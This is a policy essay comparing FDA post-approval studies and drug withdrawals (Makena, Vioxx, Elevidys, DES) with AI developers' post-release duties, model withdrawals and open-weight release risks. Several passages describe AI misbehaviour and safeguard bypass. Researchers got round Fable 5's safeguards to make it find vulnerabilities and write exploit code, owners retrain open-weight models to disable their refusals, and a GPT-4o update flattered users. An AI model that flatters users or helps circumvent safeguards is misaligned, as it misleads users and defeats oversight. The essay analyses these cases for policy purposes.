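Companies can owe the FDA two kinds of phase IV study. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which covers the year to September 2024, defines a postmarketing requirement as a study that a statute or regulation compels, and a postmarketing commitment as one that a company agrees in writing to do although no law requires it.

Until 2007 the FDA could require post-approval studies only in special cases, such as research on children. A law passed that year let it require a safety study of any new drug, either at approval or later. The FDA can use this power to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for unexpected serious risks. The company gets a schedule with dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report, and it breaks the law if it misses a date without good cause.

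The FDA can then fine the company up to $250,000 per violation. The fine grows if the company ignores a warning, but it cannot exceed $10 million in a single proceeding. A drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in $10 million in less than four days.

In the first ten years, the FDA did not fine anyone under this power. An agency spokesperson confirmed this to Mezher (2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*) and said the FDA prefers to give firms a chance to correct the problem first. Mezher searched warning letters since 2012 and found only one about a late study, sent to Merck over its diabetes drug Januvia.

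### How much of the work gets done

In 2017 Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues at Dartmouth examined 614 studies from 2009 and 2010, according to MedShadow. Five to six years after those dates, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or still going, and 20% had not started.

FDA officials replied that 88% of requirements were on schedule. They objected, fairly, that Woloshin's team had mixed requirements with commitments, and had counted studies as "not started" when the agency had cancelled them or the company had started and later stopped them. But the FDA's figure also makes companies look more punctual than they are, because a study counts as on schedule if its starting date hasn't arrived yet.

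The same problem affects the latest figures, in which 70% of open requirements are on schedule:

| Why the FDA required the study | Open studies | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, under the 2007 law | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Confirming benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
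| All | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |

Of the 1,636 studies, 616 had not begun and were not yet due to begin. Among the other 1,020, 48% were behind schedule. That figure slightly overstates how often companies fall behind, because finished studies soon drop out of the count while late ones remain year after year.

Following all the studies required in one year gives a fairer measure. The FDA imposed 316 requirements in the 2018 financial year. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late with 24%, and the FDA had excused companies from another 20%, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Most of the rest were under way or awaiting the FDA's decision.

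Companies had fulfilled 69% of the voluntary commitments they made in the same year, a higher share than for compulsory studies. This is weak evidence that voluntary commitments work better than requirements, because companies probably volunteer for easier studies, while the compulsory ones include many slow trials in children.

Those trials are later than the FDA's table suggests, because the agency treats an extended deadline for a study in children as the original one. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) used the first deadlines. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% by the first deadline and 55% in all. The FDA had extended the deadlines for over half of the 222.

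The FDA doesn't always know how the work is going. In the 2024 financial year, it never received 101 of the 750 annual progress reports that companies owed it.

### Accelerated approval

Late studies matter most when the FDA has approved a drug on the understanding that better evidence will follow. The agency created one such route, accelerated approval, in 1992 for drugs for serious diseases, partly because patients were demanding faster access. Estimates of how often companies deliver the evidence on time vary with the counting method.

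*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date (34% of the unfinished cases, but 13% of all 278 approvals). Four drugs had trials more than five years late, one of them by nearly 12 years.

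These figures leave out trials that finished late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) included them in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*. For drugs approved from 2012 to mid-2021, they found 100 required trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021. Companies completed 46 of these on time and 27 late, typically by a year. In three cases, the company withdrew the drug for that use after the deadline. The other 24 trials were still unfinished, typically almost two years after they were due.

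The promised evidence usually arrives, but a regulator that relies on it should expect about half of it to be late. Delays are less common for some groups of drugs. According to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, companies had fulfilled 26 of 52 requirements for drugs the FDA had singled out as especially promising, and were late with only five.

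A delay in confirming a drug's benefit may be a warning that the benefit is small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to regular approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to move fastest. This may be partly because a trial needs less time to show a large effect than a small one, but a company that expects good results also has a strong reason to hurry.

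### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial the drug had reduced the share of women who delivered before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

The second trial enrolled about 1,700 women, nearly four times as many as the first, and finished in late 2018. Babies whose mothers took Makena were no healthier than those whose mothers took a placebo. The drug also didn't reduce early births, the effect that had led to its approval. It can cause blood clots and depression, according to Perrone (2023), in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*.

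Makena stayed on sale for more than four years after that. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) gives the dates of the proceedings. The FDA's drug centre took almost two years to propose withdrawal, in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing nine days later, and the agency took ten months to grant one. Preparations, including disputes over documents and the choice of advisers, took another 14 months. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023.

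Covis, which had bought Makena's maker during the dispute, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that the drug might still help women at higher risk. The trial, it said, had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. FDA scientists looked in the data for a higher-risk group that the drug had helped and found none. The agency's outside advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and 14–1 to take the drug off the market, according to NPR (2023).

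The argument about the women in the trial was a weak defence of Makena, but it reflects a real difficulty with testing drugs after approval. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, few patients at high risk will accept a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of a placebo. The company may then have to recruit people who are less ill, or go to countries where the drug isn't on sale, and critics can dismiss the result whether or not it favours the drug.

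The FDA had never forced a company to withdraw a drug given this kind of early approval. According to Perrone, all the earlier makers withdrew their drugs once the agency made clear that it would act. Covis refused, and its case showed that a company could benefit from doing so.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of working, and a proper trial takes three years. The drug does 10 units of good a year if it works and 10 units of harm a year if it doesn't. Releasing it before the trial gives patients a three-year head start, worth 30 units if it works. If it doesn't work and leaves the market as soon as the trial ends, it does 30 units of harm. Early release is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 units. If the ineffective drug instead stays on sale for 12 years, as Makena did, early release is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 120 = 0,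 even though the evidence before approval is the same.

### Reform, and a lower bar

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, too late to affect Makena's withdrawal. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months instead of once a year, and sets out a clearer procedure for withdrawal.

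The first change does the most to solve the problem. A company that wants approval has a strong reason to enrol patients quickly, and patients who join before approval can't get the drug from their own doctors instead. The trial also no longer depends entirely on what the company does after approval.

But the FDA must be willing to use these powers. Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale doctor who studies the agency, told a Senate committee that it had been lenient, letting some drugs stay on the market after their confirmatory trials failed and accepting confirmatory trials that again measured only an indirect sign of benefit (*Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, 2025). HHS OIG also found, in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, that the FDA had approved three of 24 drugs despite objections from its own reviewers or its advisers. Two are now off the market, and the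 third's confirmatory trial is late.

The FDA has been asking for less evidence before approval. According to Ramachandran, two-thirds of the new drugs it approved in 2024 relied on a single main trial, compared with less than a third in 2011. In 2025 the agency introduced vouchers that entitle selected drugs to a review of one or two months instead of the standard ten. That November its leaders proposed approving treatments tailored to very small numbers of patients after a few successful cases, and having makers collect data on later patients. In February 2026 they announced that one trial with supporting evidence would be the default for new drugs in general.

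This puts the more modest claim about substitution into practice, accepting less review before release in exchange for more evidence afterwards. It is defensible when a disease is so rare that a second large trial would be impossible. Ramachandran accepts such flexibility but wants it to remain an exception, with firm requirements after approval whenever the FDA uses it.

She also reported that the FDA's drug centre had lost 1,219 staff in the 2025 financial year, up from 287 the year before. An agency that approves drugs on less evidence needs to follow up with more companies about their later studies, and the FDA now has fewer people to do it.

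### What AI developers must do after release

AI developers' duties after release mostly concern incidents. In the United States, individual states impose these duties, because Executive Order 14409 asks only for voluntary cooperation before release.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act covers both high-risk applications and the most powerful general-purpose models. Its voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the rules for the general-purpose models.

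| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
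| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all of them centre on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. California's full set of duties applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 18 hours, whereas a fine of 3% of turnover is 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. Relative to revenue, the 3% fine is roughly three times as heavy as the FDA's maximum would be for a drug with $1 billion in sales, and the threat of the FDA's fine has led few companies to finish a study.

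Only the EU requires anything like continuous monitoring. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, makers of such systems, including software that screens job applicants, will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as people use them. Developers of general-purpose models who sign the Code agree to monitor their models after release and to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

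The American laws require a developer to report only after a serious incident. SB 53 is aimed at "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A developer must report harm from such a catastrophe, any theft of model weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic published the spying campaign it discovered in September 2025, but the law probably would not have required it to report the case, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

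*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should apply SB 53, defends the law as a first step. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets public bodies check it, so that later laws can be based on better information. The report also says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a substantial gap because the law's main purpose is to produce information.

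### A named study with a date

None of these laws gives a government the power that the FDA used, though slowly, on Makena. The FDA required a trial to answer a specific question by a set date, and it could end sales of the drug if the results were poor.

A regulator could similarly let an AI developer offer a new chatbot to teenagers on condition that it compares two versions among consenting users and measures their mental health after six months. The developer would submit a plan by March and results by December. If the results were bad or the developer did not submit them, it would have to stop offering teenagers the chatbot.

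The existing duties fall short of this. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the developers decide how to assess those risks. The same is true of the six-monthly reports under the Code. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, a sanction as severe as the FDA's, but this power isn't tied to a deadline, so a developer can fail to look for slow harms without missing one.

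If Merck's only duty after releasing Vioxx had been to report disasters within 15 days, it could have complied from 1999 to 2004 without reporting anything, because no single heart attack looked like a disaster.

To require a named study by a set date, the regulator would have to know which question to ask. A developer may also replace a model before a one-year study of it ends. The regulator could get around this by attaching the duty to the service instead of the model, so that OpenAI, for example, would have to complete a study of ChatGPT however often it changed the software.

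### Lawsuits, reputation and customers

Companies may not need such rules if they have their own reasons to look for harm. A developer whose model hurts people can expect lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers.

Lawsuits may push companies to act without an order from a regulator. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Within weeks the company announced parental controls, which no regulator had ordered. Drug companies face much larger claims. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over Vioxx, nearly twice what the drug had earned in 2003 and almost 500 times the FDA's maximum fine for a late study.

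But the threat of those lawsuits had not led Merck to run a heart trial in 2001. It may even have discouraged one, because a trial that confirmed the harm would have given every plaintiff the evidence they needed. A company is liable for harm it knew about or should have known about. If it is hard to prove that the company should have known, its safest course is to avoid investigating, as Figueroa and colleagues' model predicts.

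Liability for AI is also weaker than it might have been. State legislators moved from liability towards transparency after the controversy over an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so people harmed by a model must rely on ordinary law.

Concern for reputation seems to speed up favorable results more than unfavorable ones. McGonigle and colleagues found that the results of required studies in children reached the label an average of 5.7 years after approval when they supported using the drug, and 8.3 years when they showed that it was unsafe or didn't work in children. Some of the difference may have innocent causes, such as slower recruitment for drugs that few parents want their children to try. Still, doctors prescribed without the warning during those years, and the company lost nothing as a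 result.

Customers have been no better at demanding evidence. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were late. Ramachandran asks why a company that can already charge as much as buyers will pay would pay for a study that might show its drug doesn't work.

The best counterexample is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval in 2021. Medicare refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, few others bought it, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. One large, well-informed buyer had helped get the drug off the market in under three years, while the FDA took twelve to remove Makena. But Biogen also abandoned the confirmatory trial, so it never produced the promised evidence on whether the drug helps patients.

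AI developers have few customers in Medicare's position. A bank that buys a coding assistant will notice if it deletes files, and can switch to a rival. But neither parents nor teenagers can tell whether a chatbot makes teenagers slightly more depressed on average. Customers can put pressure on a developer over harms like that only after somebody has studied them.

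## Whether a drug or a model can be taken back

When Merck stopped selling Vioxx, patients who still had pills could stop taking them, and their bodies would clear nearly all of the drug within a week. The withdrawal ended exposure in every country where Merck sold the drug, though it couldn't undo the heart attacks that had already happened. Few withdrawals are that complete. Some treatments stay in the body for life. When a developer withdraws an AI model, copies may remain on the computers of people it can't find.

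### Six years to the first withdrawal

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched medical databases, regulators' websites and textbooks for medicines withdrawn in at least one country because of side effects. The withdrawals ran from 1953 to 2013, and the most common reason was liver damage. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. The interval was a year or less for a quarter of the medicines and 15 years or more for another quarter. It did not consistently shorten over the decades.

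Some of those years went on sensible checking, since a first report rarely shows that a drug caused the harm. But the checking seldom produced strong proof, and in 72% of cases the evidence for withdrawal consisted of anecdotal reports. The six-year figure may also understate the delay for harmful drugs in general, because the sample excludes those that no country ever withdrew.

Of the 462 medicines, only 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawal was significantly less likely in Africa than on other continents. Countries can reasonably differ, since one with no affordable alternative may keep a drug that a richer one withdraws. Still, some governments' essential medicines lists include drugs that other governments have banned, which is the subject of *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*.

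A manufacturer that sells the same drug in many countries can withdraw it from all of them, which no single regulator can do. In a related count by the same Oxford researchers, manufacturers had started the first withdrawal for 28 of the 40 medicines that were eventually withdrawn worldwide.

Patients sometimes want a withdrawn drug back. Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, left the American market in November 2000, nine months after its approval, because some patients had suffered severe bowel complications and a few had died. Other patients told the FDA that nothing else had worked for them, and in 2002 the agency let the drug return, with restrictions on who could prescribe it and to whom.

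### Treatments that stay in the body

A patient can't stop taking a gene therapy. Typically, a modified virus carries a working gene into the patient's cells, and doctors can't remove the gene afterward. A regulator that suspends such a product protects only people who haven't had it yet.

Elevidys is a single infusion for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 and widened the approval a year later. In March 2025 its maker, Sarepta, disclosed that a teenager had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June it disclosed a second such death. Both boys had lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying the drug for patients who could no longer walk.

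In July news emerged that a man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying it for boys who could still walk, but gave in three days later. The FDA was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil, which it concluded the treatment had not caused. On 28 July it said shipments could resume for boys who could walk. In November it removed the approval for patients who couldn't walk, added a boxed warning about liver failure, and required a study of about 200 patients, each followed for at least a year.

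The suspension could not help the hundreds of boys who had already had the infusion. Their doctors could only test their livers often and treat any damage early. The chance to treat harm early is one reason the FDA recommends long follow-up for gene therapies: up to five years for those that use the same kind of virus as Elevidys, and up to 15 for those that alter the patient's DNA. Skysona, a gene therapy for a rare brain disease in boys, shows why the longer period may be necessary. By 2025, 10 of the 67 patients in its trials had developed blood cancer, some of them years after treatment.

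Even so, a regulator keeps some control over a gene therapy, because doctors give it to one patient at a time. If a patient dies, the FDA can still protect people who have not yet been treated.

### GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI can remove a hosted model from every user at once. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and replaced it within days. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

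OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to give users one model instead of a confusing menu, not because it was dangerous, so the company lost little by reversing the decision. But the episode showed how attached people can become to a particular model, and that attachment could itself be harmful. The 16-year-old whose suicide led his parents to sue OpenAI later that month had been talking to GPT-4o. A developer that wanted to withdraw a model because some users had become dependent on it would face the loudest protests from those users.

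In September OpenAI took the less drastic step of starting to pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a more cautious model, but some users objected to that as well. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after its first attempt, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people minded, because only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of 800 million users would still be 800,000 people.

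The company could have switched the model off on any of those days. It delayed because it chose to keep customers happy. A regulator that relies on a developer's ability to withdraw a model should therefore ask who would make the developer withdraw it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government made the decision about Fable 5. Anthropic released the model for general use on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

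Amazon's chief executive raised the problem on Thursday 11 June, and White House officials spent much of Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them they had misunderstood the problem. Officials then gave the company a 90-minute deadline, according to Demir's *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026). A source also said that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release.

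At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received notice of export controls from the Commerce Department, which cited national security. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

One country's order shut Fable down worldwide about a day after Amazon's warning. Drug regulators almost never act this fast. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, the shutdown would be the best available example of monitoring after release making up for a fault that testing had missed.

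Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the concern, and said that a narrow way round the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to another model that evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

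By the following Monday, more than 100 cybersecurity experts had called for the suspension to be reversed, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable back the next day.

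Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on this and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

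Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted AI that did not depend on it. De Mooy similarly notes that American universities, health systems and banks discovered without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they relied on. Easy recall improves safety when a product is dangerous, but it also makes mistaken recalls more likely, and these do the most harm to people who have built something on the product.

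### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off remotely, because each copy runs on its owner's computer without contacting the developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has been downloaded more than three million times a month from a single website, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Many of those downloads are probably repeats by the same companies' machines, but to withdraw the model, OpenAI would have to find every copy and get each owner to agree to delete it.

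Owners can also remove the safeguards. A hosted model usually has filters that check what goes in and comes out, but these are separate programs, and someone with their own copy doesn't have to run them. The model's trained refusal of dangerous requests is harder to remove because it is part of the parameters, but further training can change those. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They think practical defences can only make harmful retraining more laborious.

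A company may also weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it retrains the model on its own harmless documents, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. If the original developer publishes a repaired version, the company is protected only if it chooses to install it.

The developer also gets no logs from these copies, so it can't spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to a user. Licences that forbid certain uses don't help much, because the developer can't see who is breaking them.

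An open-weight release is harder to reverse than a gene therapy. When the FDA suspended Elevidys, no new patients received it. But after a developer deletes a model's weights from a website, people who already have copies can keep giving them to new users. Those users may harm people who had never heard of the model.

### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

If anyone can retrain a model, a developer who tests only the original version learns little about what others may turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained it as a capable attacker might, to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They also gave it tools such as web browsing and compared the result with other models.

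They found that even this version generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI hosts and had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and went ahead.

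An irreversible release needs this kind of test because it measures what the product could become. It is far more demanding than trying a few hostile prompts on the finished model. But o3 is a misleading standard in one respect, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut off their access. A model with equal skills and no such controls is more dangerous.

OpenAI's result also reflects only what its own team could get out of the model with 2025 methods. If somebody finds a better way to train it in 2027, that limit no longer applies, and OpenAI can't change the model in response. A drug already on the market at least doesn't become more potent when chemists learn more.

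A more durable approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before the model can learn it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, even after some retraining. However, OpenAI found one version of this filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

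### What is still possible afterwards

A developer that regrets publishing a model can ask websites to remove it. That makes the model harder to find and keeps it from people who aren't very determined. In 2024 the company Runway deleted a popular image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other users soon offered copies on the same site.

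Takedowns should work better for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from people with substantial resources. Most people without that hardware would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which could refuse to run the model. Such a refusal would be much less effective against a model like gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single high-end chip.

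Researchers can also trace which published models descend from which, because a retrained model's parameters usually resemble its parent's. They can then warn websites about variants that have lost their safeguards, but they can't trace copies that nobody publishes. Marks that developers hide in a model's output are no more reliable, because someone with a copy of the model can often remove them by retraining it.

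The most promising response is to strengthen defenses against misuse, which doesn't require finding the copies. Software companies can fix the vulnerabilities a model is good at finding, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. These measures work against every model, open or hosted, but they take time. If somebody published a dangerous model tomorrow, a hospital that needs two years to replace its old software would be exposed for those two years.

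### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights say that the features that make a model impossible to recall also make it useful. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits in detail. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, so some of them have a commercial interest in the argument.

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking permission. They can check the developer's claims, search the parameters for signs of deception, and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. A company that hosts its model can restrict all of this, and the version an outsider tested last month may no longer exist.

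Open-weight models also benefit defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers and search its systems for weaknesses without sending patient records or details of its security to another company. Nobody can take the model away from the hospital. In June 2026, security teams that depended on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of an order they could not have predicted, while those using an open-weight model carried on as before.

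Zhang doubts that defenders will gain more from AI than attackers. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them and may hesitate to trust an unreliable AI tool with a critical system. He cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in the short term. The balance probably depends on the target. Large software companies can fix a flaw and send out the update within days, but a water company may be unable to fix one in twenty-year-old equipment.

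The supporters also make an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They say withholding a model protects nobody if a student can find the same information in a textbook or get it from ten other models. Bengio and colleagues, cited by Tse and colleagues, say the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision. Anthropic also argued from marginal risk when it showed that models weaker than Fable, its hosted model, could match what Fable had done. But Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on what to compare a model with, and the result can depend on that choice. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with Chinese models of similar ability only because other companies had already published them.

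Small differences in test scores can also hide large differences in risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker using existing models has a 50% chance of completing each one. He completes all five about 3% of the time. If a new model raises his chance at each step to 60%, he succeeds about 8% of the time, or two and a half times as often.

### When small additions add up

Successive developers may each truthfully say that their release adds little to the danger from existing models. Each published model becomes part of what people can already do, so the next release is compared with a more dangerous baseline. Withdrawing old models could lower that baseline, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are open.

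Suppose existing models do 100 units of harm a year, and every new release adds 10% to the total. A regulator that allows any release adding no more than 10% would allow them all. What happens next depends on how much defenders reduce the harm between one release and the next:

| Releases | Defences stay the same | Defences cut harm by 5% each time | Defences cut harm by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
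| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 125 | 95 |
| 10 | 259 | 155 | 90 |
| 20 | 673 | 241 | 82 |

So considering marginal risk resolves the objection only if defences improve about as fast as models do. That may well be true of ordinary cyberattacks, since software patches spread quickly and defenders use the same models. It seems much less likely for biological weapons, because governments can't distribute immunity to a new pathogen as quickly as companies distribute a patch.

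The regulator could instead set a limit on the total. If it allowed no more than 150 units, and defences stayed the same, it would approve four releases and refuse the fifth. The fifth developer would correctly complain that its model was no worse than the four before it, but any limit has to exclude some model, and the alternative is a rule that never refuses anything. The benefits also add up, so the right limit depends on how much the fifth model would help people who already have the first four.

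Developers also argue that if they don't publish a model, a rival soon will. Zhang and others estimate that open-weight models are about six months to a year behind the best hosted ones, so this is probably true for many capabilities. But the timing still matters. If a model causes 100 units of harm a year, releasing it six months before an equivalent one adds 50 units of harm and gives defenders six months less to prepare.

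Waiting also keeps a choice open, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back. Casper and colleagues suggest offering a model through the developer's own servers first and watching for unexpected uses before publishing it. Özcan and colleagues would similarly make each step towards openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. A hosted trial can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model, so the developer would still need to run its own worst-case tests.

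### Stolen weights

All of this can apply to a model whose developer never intended to publish it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already shared them widely.

LLaMA was not very dangerous, but a thief who took the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would have a tool for finding and exploiting security holes, and could remove its safeguards. A spy agency that stole the weights would have good reason not to post them online, so fewer people would have the model than after an open release. But those people would have the skill and money to use it, and the developer might never learn that they had it. Defenders would gain nothing, since they would not have a copy.

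A developer that asks for lighter review because it can switch its model off should have to show that it can keep the weights from being stolen. If they were stolen, shutting down the service would cut off the hospitals that use the model to protect themselves but would not stop the thief's copy from working.

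## Harm done before monitoring can act

Even a complete recall can come too late to prevent harm. Some harms take decades to appear. Others happen all at once, spread within minutes, or occur during development. Monitoring after release fails for a different reason in each case, and review before release doesn't always do better.

### Cancers a generation later

American doctors began giving diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women in the 1940s because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the control group. That November the FDA warned doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women.

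The FDA approved DES for use in pregnancy in 1947, and it took about 24 years to detect the harm. Thalidomide's damage was visible at birth, but the daughters of women who took DES did not fall ill until they had grown up. Once the harm was detected, the response took only seven months. Doctors could easily stop prescribing the drug, but this did not help the daughters whose mothers had already taken it.

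A longer trial before approval would almost certainly have missed the cancer too. Later studies estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 daughters. Researchers would have had to follow 3,000 daughters for about twenty years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, by the rule of three.

Testing whether DES worked would have been much quicker. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago published a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women in which the drug did not prevent miscarriages. The law did not yet require drugs to be effective, and some doctors kept prescribing DES for another 18 years. If the FDA could have ended that use in 1953 for lack of benefit, it would have prevented the cancers caused by those later prescriptions, even though nobody yet knew that DES caused cancer. Testing a product's benefits before release is therefore worthwhile even when nobody can test for its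 slowest harms.

A test of benefit helps less with products that work. Suppose a coding model leaves the same subtle weakness in thousands of programs, and attackers discover it five years later. By then the developer has probably retired the model, but the programs are still running. They did what their owners wanted, so they would have passed a test of benefit.

### When one event is the whole loss

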